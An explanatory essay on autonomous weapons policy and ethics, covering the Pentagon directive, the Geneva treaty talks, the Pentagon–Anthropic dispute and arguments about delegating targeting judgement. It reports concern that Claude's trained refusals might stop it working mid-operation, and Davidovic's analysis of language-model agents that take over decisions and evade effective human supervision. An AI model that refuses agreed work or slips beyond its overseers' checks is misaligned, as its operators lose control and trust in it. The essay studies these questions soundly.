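The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and only sets requirements, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023). Developers have to test weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials have to review an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it and again before fielding it, though some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The revision lengthened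 the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but according to Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on these weapons, noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, although the agency has played an active role in armed drone operations. It also wanted the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers, which let a weapon skip the senior review.

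The Pentagon's central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or specify when anyone has to exercise the judgement. An operator who marks a vehicle has clearly exercised judgement. A commander who sends a drone into a valley to hunt launchers could say that he has too, because he judged how many other vehicles were there, how well the detector works and how long to let the drone search. The senior reviewers would have to decide whether this is enough.

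It makes sense to leave the standard open because the need for human judgement varies. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea may be safer without a person in the loop, because a person would react too slowly, whereas an attack in a town needs far more human attention. But an open standard also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular weapon falls short.

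Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in the directive. One told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so that practice can change while the directive stays the same.

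The same report suggests that planners expect practice to change. Bloomberg had reviewed a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes a future shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future warfare and advances by adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems", but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It includes a call for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

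### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security still described the update as pending in July. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version.

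The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. Trump wants the military to adopt AI faster, and wants that AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable. By controllable he means that people can watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. If this is read literally, nobody could control a drone during the 20 seconds after it lost its link. The Pentagon could solve this by counting limits set in advance as control, such as a boundary or a time after which the drone must stop, or it could make an exception for the final approach. The memorandum leaves that choice to the people who write the update.

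The Pentagon is planning for autonomous warfare before the definitions are settled. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

### Britain reconsiders

Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British officials were considering a change in the same direction and might lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

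Officials are reportedly considering a change to Britain's policy, but that doesn't mean the policy has changed. If Britain does change it, the government could still claim to be keeping its 2017 promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons, because the defence ministry's definition at the time would not have covered a drone that searches a valley for launchers.

The official's argument is partly persuasive, because British soldiers will die if Russian drones can keep attacking under jamming and British ones can't. But terminal guidance already solves much of that problem while leaving the choice of target to a person. The argument supports letting drones choose their own targets only where no operator could have marked one before the link failed, such as deep behind enemy lines. It also doesn't address how often a searching drone would hit the wrong vehicle. A top American special operations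 officer quoted in the same report was more cautious, saying troops must make sure that AI uses violence only where they intend it to.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Campaigners want another protocol for autonomous weapons, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block it.

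From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts did not settle whether the agreement should be binding.

Drafts from these talks used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This resembles the American wording, and "context-appropriate" leaves as much room for argument as "appropriate" does, but the drafts add "control". A commander who picks the valley, the hour and the type of target has exercised judgement before launch. Control suggests that someone can also affect what happens afterwards, by watching the drone or stopping it. A government that wanted to use searching drones under jamming might accept "judgement" and resist "control", or argue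 that limits set in advance are a form of control.

In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the experts' draft text captured much of the substance of the discussions and reflected areas where governments' positions converged, but it wanted several critical elements added. In another paper, it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding agreement.

The agreement it wants would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others. It would therefore ban a drone that looks for fighters but could allow one that attacks only rocket launchers, perhaps with limits on where and how long it may search. The distinction makes sense because fighters are much harder to recognise than launchers. But it would be hard to enforce, because a launcher usually has a crew, and a drone that targets the vehicle kills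 them too.

Support for negotiations was broad. In 2025, 39 members of the convention judged an earlier draft ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, and the ICRC agreed (ICRC, 2025). In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated their joint appeal for binding rules and said the risks had grown since they first made it (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an agreement.

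Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The groups argued that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, and that rules would be harder to agree once the weapons were in routine use.

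The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press, says that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty, that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which probably has more experience with these drones than any other country except Russia, supported a protocol or was open to one. A treaty along the ICRC's lines would not obviously forbid the guidance that most Ukrainian drones of this kind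 use.

After talks that ran through the night, the delegates agreed early on 21 November that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument, which is diplomats' general word for any agreement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said it settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

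Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, Anews reported that day. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted such an agreement concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

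Nakamitsu has a point, because the convention's members had never agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But the mandate creates no new restrictions, and the governments that blocked negotiations in November can also block a binding text in 2028. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated treaties outside the convention, and neither the United States nor Russia joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence the countries that signed it, but it would not bind the United States or Russia, two of the governments whose drones matter most.

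Until governments agree on something more specific, the existing law of armed conflict applies. A commander who launches a drone that searches for targets must expect it to distinguish launchers from lorries well enough, and must expect that the harm to civilians will not be excessive. Governments have not agreed how reliably the drone must make that distinction, or how much a person must be able to do after launch.

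### Anthropic's limits on Claude

There is no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. One of the few outright bans was in Anthropic's terms of use, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon began over those terms.

The Pentagon started using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in court filings that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations kept Claude out of defence contract work.

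Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. It also argued that the government was using a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against an ordinary American contractor that had been open about its restrictions.

The Pentagon argued that if commanders relied on a model whose maker had trained it to refuse certain tasks, it might refuse in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said troops would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

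On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the reasoning. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

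A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down the designation under the other law and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

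On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear its case. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

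The Pentagon and Anthropic are arguing about different risks. The Pentagon is right that software which unexpectedly refuses to work can get soldiers killed. That is a reason not to buy Claude for such work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about reliability. Anthropic's restriction applies only to its own models. The Pentagon can use another company's model, and a drone that follows a marked vehicle doesn't need a language model.

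Trump's June memorandum would make such restrictions harder for any supplier to keep. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "prevent use of" AI that troops depend on. That wording could cover a model trained to refuse certain orders.

### Whether these rules reach software that produces intelligence

Directive 3000.09, the Geneva talks and Anthropic's restriction on weapons all cover systems that attack without a person selecting the target. None of the three covers Maven, because it finds and ranks targets but leaves the selection to an officer. Claude was used in Maven during the war with Iran, while Anthropic still refused to allow it in fully autonomous weapons.

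Bondar and Mande consider this a serious gap. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs the drones. They want the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator.

The current definition arguably covers some of this already. If a program identifies a launcher and sends a homing drone to attack it, and no person chooses the target, the program and the drone together select and engage the target, so they are an autonomous weapon. The drone isn't semi-autonomous, because no operator selected its target. The systems in the April doctrine, in which AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor, could fall into the same category if those actions include attacks. Writing this into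 the directive would still help, because a developer could otherwise submit the drone for review and leave out the program.

But even the wider definition would not cover software that only produces intelligence. If a program flags a farm building as hiding two launchers and an officer must then approve the strike, a human has intervened. The program has still replaced the analysts' judgement, and the officer may have little other information.

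Other rules apply less directly to such software. The analytic standards of Directive 203 cover what American intelligence agencies produce, whatever tools they use. Trump's memorandum orders a separate policy for AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing it. It also rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on such AI and the associated guidance. That guidance, from 2024, barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. The public does not yet know whether the new policy will include a similar warning.

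The law of armed conflict applies to the software through the people who use it. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, whether the report comes from an analyst or a program. This duty doesn't require anyone to review the program beforehand the way American officials must review an autonomous weapon.

Under Directive 3000.09, an American drone that may attack any launcher in one valley for 20 minutes would normally need approval from senior officials before being fielded. The directive would not require that approval for a program that labels 1,000 buildings as launcher sites and passes each one to an officer who has about a minute to approve it, although errors in its labels could kill far more people.

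## Whether judgement about threats can be delegated

An officer who has a minute to approve a strike on a building can't work out for himself whether it hides launchers, so he has to rely on the person or machine that concluded it does. Commanders relied on other people's judgement long before they had software. In the farmhouse example, analysts watched the drone video for the commander.

Delegating a judgement means accepting someone else's answer in place of one's own. A commander delegates least when he asks an analyst only for an observation (is there a man beside the road?), more when he asks for a conclusion (is he planting a bomb?), and most when he lets someone act on that conclusion without checking with him again. He keeps the legal duty to verify the target in all three cases. People disagree about whether giving the same work to a machine changes anything important.

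### What a subordinate can do that a machine can't

People can misjudge threats too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. They had been fighting for 20 hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

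Ramos could have asked his snipers exactly what they had seen. They could have refused to fire if they thought the order was wrong. The Army could have punished them if they had been reckless, though Ramos told his own commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A machine differs from a sniper in all three respects, but sometimes by less than people assume.

Questioning helps because it can expose weak evidence, such as a sniper having seen movement but no weapons. A language model will also answer questions, but its answer may not describe how it reached its conclusion. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give two reasons why users can't see how such systems work. A system may be opaque in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to check. It may also be opaque in principle,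 because nobody, including its developers, knows what its learned patterns correspond to.

People can't fully explain their judgements either. A sniper who says that a figure "moved like a fighter" may not be able to say exactly what he noticed. The commander most needs to know which evidence the conclusion rests on, and software can provide some of that information if engineers make it record which images and reports it used.

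A program can refuse an order, and the Pentagon worried that Claude might do so in the middle of an operation. But a program refuses what its makers trained it to refuse, and whoever controls it can retrain it, whereas a commander can't quickly retrain a lieutenant. Human refusal therefore matters most when the commander is the danger, though it may not be reliable. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin cites a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on American troops in Iraq, in which 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

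Nobody can punish a machine, which raises the question of who is responsible for its mistakes. But blame improves threat assessments only if the prospect of being blamed makes people more careful. Software doesn't get careless, although the people who build and use it can.

A commander also knows his subordinates. Wood and Rebera point out that good superiors give each person as much freedom as he can handle, and that a commander who sees a soldier in distress will give him explicit orders so that he has less to decide. They think an operator can get to know a system in a similar way, as a handler knows an animal. Machines have an advantage here, because testers can run one model on 10,000 images and count its mistakes, which they can't do with a human officer. The count is a much less reliable guide to how the model will handle scenes unlike the test images, though, and developers may replace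 the model within weeks.

The most important of these differences for judging a threat correctly is whether the commander can find out what a conclusion is based on. Refusal and blame matter because they restrain commanders who give unlawful orders, and because they give victims somebody to hold to account.

### The case for delegating

Arkin argues that people often behave badly in war, that machines could behave better, and that if they do, using them would save civilians. Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War* quotes Anderson and Waxman on the moral view behind this argument. They hold that the moral test is whether a soldier or machine reliably acts as it should and performs well enough. The law of targeting can be read similarly, because it requires reasonable certainty and feasible precautions from attackers but doesn't require the certainty to come from a human observer.

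Arkin cites plenty of evidence that people fall short. In the 2006 report, about 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin also blames stress for errors of perception. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and he cites research that partly attributes this to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe.

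He gives six reasons why machines might do better:

- They don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure.
- They may get better sensors than people have.
- They have no fear or anger.
- They need not be prone to scenario fulfilment.
- They can combine more information, faster.
- They could watch the soldiers beside them and report violations.

The drone crew in the Uruzgan strike had several of these advantages. They sat in Nevada, in no danger, with hours to watch, but they still misjudged the convoy, partly because they were trying to protect the troops in Khod. A machine that gave those troops the same priority would also tend to classify people as threats. Machines can also acquire something like scenario fulfilment from their training data, as the NSA's program did when it partly learned its makers' existing beliefs about couriers.

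The survey is also better evidence about infantry than about analysts. Most of its questions concern troops who meet civilians face to face, while an analyst watching a screen in Florida has no physical contact with civilians.

Arkin argues that if machines come to do better than people, armies should use them. He doesn't claim that machines will be perfect or that suitable ones exist, and he says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. The unsolved problems he lists include distinguishing combatants from noncombatants, putting the law into a form that machines can use, and making clear who is responsible.

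The philosopher Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. He concludes that the standard for protecting civilians from such attacks is perfection, because soldiers can always choose not to commit them. On this view, a machine that merely does better than the average soldier is still unacceptable unless the number of deaths is all that counts.

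Sparrow is right about deliberate and negligent killing. But many mistaken drone strikes involve honest misidentification, where the legal standard is reasonable certainty. If a program mistook fewer lorries for launchers than analysts did in the same conditions, civilians would gain nothing from a commander choosing analysts instead.

Some defenders of drones say that civilians would choose them. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to Pakistani army operations, which destroy far more. He answers that choosing the lesser of two threats isn't consenting to either. That seems correct, though their preference may still be good evidence about which threat is more dangerous.

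### Prediction and judgement

Arkin treats the problem mainly as one of performance. The most influential objection from economics is that machines perform only one part of a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, so recognising a launcher in an image counts as prediction even though it concerns the present. Judgement means deciding what is valuable, including how bad each kind of mistake would be. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes human judgement more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

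Simple arithmetic shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a man is planting a bomb, *L* the harm of killing him if he isn't, and *M* the harm of letting him go if he is. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *M*)

If a commander considers a wrongful killing nine times as bad as a missed bomber, *p* has to exceed 90%. If he considers the two equally bad, 50% is enough. Software may estimate *p*, but video can't show how bad each mistake would be, which is what *L* and *M* measure. The law also limits the values the commander may choose, so he can't rate a farmer's life so low that a 50% probability counts as reasonable certainty.

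Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how much data there is and how hard it is to say what one wants:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

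A defender of delegation can reply that a commander may set *L* and *M* once and let software apply them to 1,000 buildings. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, saying that people can automate a decision if they can define precisely, in advance, when to take which action. So, on their account, machines can apply a judgement as long as a person supplies it beforehand.

They doubt that this is often possible in war. They compare it to medicine, where some diagnoses point to one obvious treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes depends on the patient. War is harder still because the enemy adapts. If insurgents learn that software flags men who dig at night, they can dig by day or pay a farmer to do it, and then both the data and the commander's instructions are out of date.

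Prediction is also harder to separate from judgement than the theory suggests. Whoever labels a training image "militant" has already decided what makes someone a militant. A program that reproduces the label makes a prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but that prediction contains the labeller's judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) repeats the forecast that military AI will make people more important. In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) cites their article as the opposite of his own view. He argues, mainly from reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, that such systems reduce the operator to a minor part of the process and that the "human in the loop" has become a "convenient fallacy". The two positions are compatible because Goldfarb and Lindsay describe what an army needs to use AI well, and an army that needs more human judgement can still use less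 of it.

### Reckoning, context and categories

Ramos's own objection is that "AI computes; it does not judge". The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he calls what computers do "reckoning". Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world, which means caring whether the thing described is really there and taking responsibility for getting it right. Computers process descriptions, and nothing is at stake for them if a description is false.

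A critic could answer that the man by the road needs the observer to be right, and that caring does not guarantee this. Ramos cared a great deal and still shot at the wrong place. The best response is that caring helps in unfamiliar cases, because someone who cares what is really in the picture may notice that none of the available labels fits and ask questions, while a detector with a fixed list will pick a label or miss the object. That is a claim about performance, though, and experiments could test it.

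Ramos's experience supports part of his argument. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake, and he wants machines to inform the decision without making it. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to mistake for a target. His example of a harder case is a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. But one mistaken shooting by a person can't show that people judge such scenes better than machines would.

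Sparrow argues that a camera cannot show whether someone is a combatant, because that depends on context and often on politics. In some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a tank may be a decommissioned one that children climb on in a playground. Attackers are also forbidden to kill combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but an unconscious soldier lying apart from his comrades can look just like one waiting in ambush.

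Sparrow thought in 2016 that a computer could hardly make these distinctions without human-level intelligence. That looks less certain now, because language models can read a report on local customs and apply it to a description of a man with a rifle. Nobody has published evidence that they do this reliably in a real war. Sparrow accepted that the problem is much easier in restricted settings, such as submarine warfare or a tank battle in an area without civilians, and that machines might even outperform people there.

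According to Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War*, Lucy Suchman argues that automation compounds existing problems in the criteria for who counts as a threat, which often rest on ethnic stereotypes and questionable behavioural profiles. Her objection would remain even if machines became very good with context, because a program that applies the wrong criteria perfectly will find the wrong people more efficiently.

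This is a good argument, but it applies to people as well. The crew and analysts in Uruzgan used the label "military-aged male" without help from software. Software increases the scale of the problem, because it can use one bad criterion to mark thousands of people before anybody examines the results. Armies should therefore correct a criterion before they automate it, but Suchman's point doesn't show that people would apply a good criterion better than software would.

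### Lawful targets that a person might spare

Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system could classify every target correctly and still miss reasons not to attack. They use the "naked soldier" cases that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, in which a soldier looks through his sights and sees an enemy soldier taking a bath. The law lets him attack members of the enemy's forces at any time, but many soldiers in this position have found that they couldn't shoot.

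Their argument depends on two claims. One is that details such as a man taking a bath or enjoying the sunshine can matter morally even though they don't change his legal status. The other is that nobody can list all such details in advance, so nobody can program or train a system to respond to all of them. People, however, can respond to them without having looked for them.

Both claims are open to dispute. The soldier in the bath may put on his uniform and kill somebody the next day, so sparing him isn't obviously right. Wood and Rebera don't take a position on that, and say only that a machine would not recognise the question. The discretion that allows soldiers to show mercy also allows them to take revenge, and Arkin's survey suggests that anger is common.

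Engineers might have the machine refer unusual cases to a person. Sparrow found this idea circular, because recognising that a case is morally difficult takes the same kind of understanding as resolving it. He seems right about subtle cases, although a crude rule, such as asking a person whenever the target appears to be undressed or asleep, would catch some difficult cases.

The argument that delegation removes a chance for mercy matters most where a person would otherwise have watched the target. Artillery crews who fire at a map reference never see the people they might hit, so letting software aim the gun removes no such chance. A drone crew may watch a man for hours and see him play with his children, so replacing them with a machine would remove an opportunity for restraint.

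Sparrow's own main objection is about respect. He builds on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. When an attacker considers whether someone is a civilian, she acknowledges that he might have a right not to be killed. Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon chooses the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live.

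Sparrow also acknowledges that this version of the argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's weapon, then a human has decided to kill, much as with a long-range missile. What counts as disrespect would then depend largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of the dead. Sparrow thinks such conventions matter enough to support a ban on autonomous weapons. He may be right, but the argument has less force against decision-support software, because an officer still decides about each target, however badly informed he is.

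### When judgement runs out

Most of these objections compare a machine with an alert person, but after 20 hours of fighting the alternative to the machine may be someone who can barely think. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and too many decisions and recovers with rest, and they write that the right military decision is sometimes to take a nap.

They conclude from this that a commander should, by default, not use an opaque system. She should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for later decisions, and only after trying predictable software and other people.

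In one example, an enemy is massing aircraft and ground forces but hasn't attacked. The commander can cope for now, but won't be able to if a second front opens or saboteurs strike behind her lines. Her staff are just as busy. She could then let software analyse part of the surveillance data, let interceptors launch automatically when preset conditions are met, or hand over the entire targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Each option frees a different amount of her attention and carries a different risk.

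They also propose a check for afterwards. If a commander delegated anything to an opaque system, she should have used up nearly all of her own capacity for judgement by the end of the day. If she has much left, she delegated more than she needed to. They hope this check will stop people from losing skills by relying on machines.

The rule sensibly treats attention as limited, which people who simply demand human control tend to ignore. The meter is less convincing, because a commander who plans to finish the day near 0 has almost nothing left if the battle continues into the night. She also needs good judgement to notice that her judgement is failing, so the people who most need to delegate may be the least able to tell. Wood and Rebera partly address this by saying that superiors should take such decisions away from people who can't make them well, but in their example the superiors are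 overloaded too.

### Davidovic's argument against language-model agents

Wood and Rebera assume that the commander can decide how much to hand over. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that with some systems this decision also passes to the machine. She writes about agents built on language models, which make a plan, use tools such as databases and sensors to carry it out, check the results and repeat the cycle until they reach their goal.

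Davidovic concentrates on agents for data fusion and battle management. She bases her discussion on Lattice, a platform from the American company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors, recommends actions and can pass orders to drones and weapons. There is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice. Davidovic expects armed forces to use agents for this work because they suit it so well. She notes that in January 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

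Older fusion software needs people to specify beforehand what it should look for. An agent could take a new request in the middle of an operation. Davidovic imagines a commander who says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and it names the most likely truck. She identifies four features that make this possible, and argues that each takes something away from people:

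| Feature | What the agent does | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Decides when to send another sensor, when the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person | The decision about how much evidence is enough |
| Interpretation | Reads reports, sensor data and its own instructions, and settles conflicts between them | A clear view of how it read the rules and the evidence |
| Goal-directedness | Breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes | Control over what the order means in practice |
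| Dynamic memory | Uses past events, for example by raising the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush | The ability to tell a mistake from better knowledge |

Davidovic says that this moves two kinds of authority from people to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices with moral and legal weight. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and obligation to form justified beliefs. She thinks that programming a rule about when to ask a human doesn't fully solve the problem if a language model still has to interpret the rule.

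She then asks why people want human judgement in targeting. Some want safety, others want somebody to be responsible, and others care about human dignity or stable institutions. She proposes a minimum that she thinks all these aims require: human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. Why a force struck one target and not another often depends mainly on data fusion and intelligence analysis. If an agent interprets that information, human judgement is missing from the most important part of the explanation. She concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

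Davidovic answers three objections, including the objection that people exercised judgement when they developed and tested the agent. She replies that their judgement is too far from the result, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans may do things that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks the agent makes too many decisions too quickly for that, so the supervisor would need another AI tool to monitor it, and that tool would also interpret things. The supervisor would then be checking whether the tool works properly instead of judging whether a truck is a target.

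Most armed forces would object that an officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone who looked like the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but her mistake is mainly due to what the police officer chose to leave out.

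Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic because these agents are already spreading. She recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as a main safeguard where it can't work, because in those cases it is "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections. She wants new kinds of testing, including deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She thinks human involvement can reduce the safety risks of some other military AI, such as software that recognises targets for one-way attack drones.

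### Whether the argument proves too much

Human analysts also choose what a commander sees. In Uruzgan, one analyst concluded that the convoy was leaving, but the pilot never passed this on. The captain, like the prosecutor, relied on information that other people had selected. If Davidovic's argument rules out language-model agents for this reason, it might rule out intelligence staffs too.

Her minimum requires the explanation for a strike to include human judgement, but not necessarily the commander's. The explanation for the Uruzgan strike includes many human judgements, most of them bad, and investigators could ask the pilot why he had kept quiet. If an agent had not passed on the analyst's message, they might have found only that the model ranked it as low priority. An agent therefore removes the analysts' judgement, since the commander never made that part of the judgement.

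Davidovic's prosecutor example supports the claim that a final signature may explain very little. But the one who hid the alibi was human, so the example gives no reason to prefer a human filter to a mechanical one. To justify that preference, she also has to claim that people can question and correct a human filter in ways they can't with an agent. This is plausible, but it depends partly on how the agent is designed. An agent that had to list every report it left out would be easier to check than a police officer with something to hide.

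Her distinction between agents and older software is also blurry. People choose the threshold of an ordinary detector, but they don't choose the patterns it learns, and nobody can check thousands of its outputs in real time either. Her argument works better against an agent that decides for itself when to involve a person than against one that only summarises reports and links each sentence to its source. Since she recommends controls outside the language model, she seems to accept that designers can return some of the lost authority to people. If so, her conclusion should depend on how a particular agent works and how far users can inspect it.

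### A man digging beside a road

In this invented example, a drone's infrared camera shows a man digging beside a road at two in the morning. American convoys use the road, and insurgents have planted bombs there. A house stands 60 metres away.

The two sides mostly agree about recognition, which here means identifying the figure as a man with a shovel. Arkin expects machines to have better sensors than people, and Ramos welcomes software that flags contradictions. Both could accept a program that finds the man and alerts an analyst. Sparrow would warn that a shovel can look like a rifle from some angles, so the analyst should check the image before anyone relies on the label.

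The video can't show the man's status, meaning whether he belongs to an armed group. Software could search old reports for mentions of the house and its owner. Arkin hopes that machines will eventually judge a person's status, but he lists this among the unsolved problems. Sparrow and Suchman would not delegate this judgement, because it depends on local circumstances and on what counts as membership. The man's status may not matter, since even a civilian loses protection from attack while planting a bomb.

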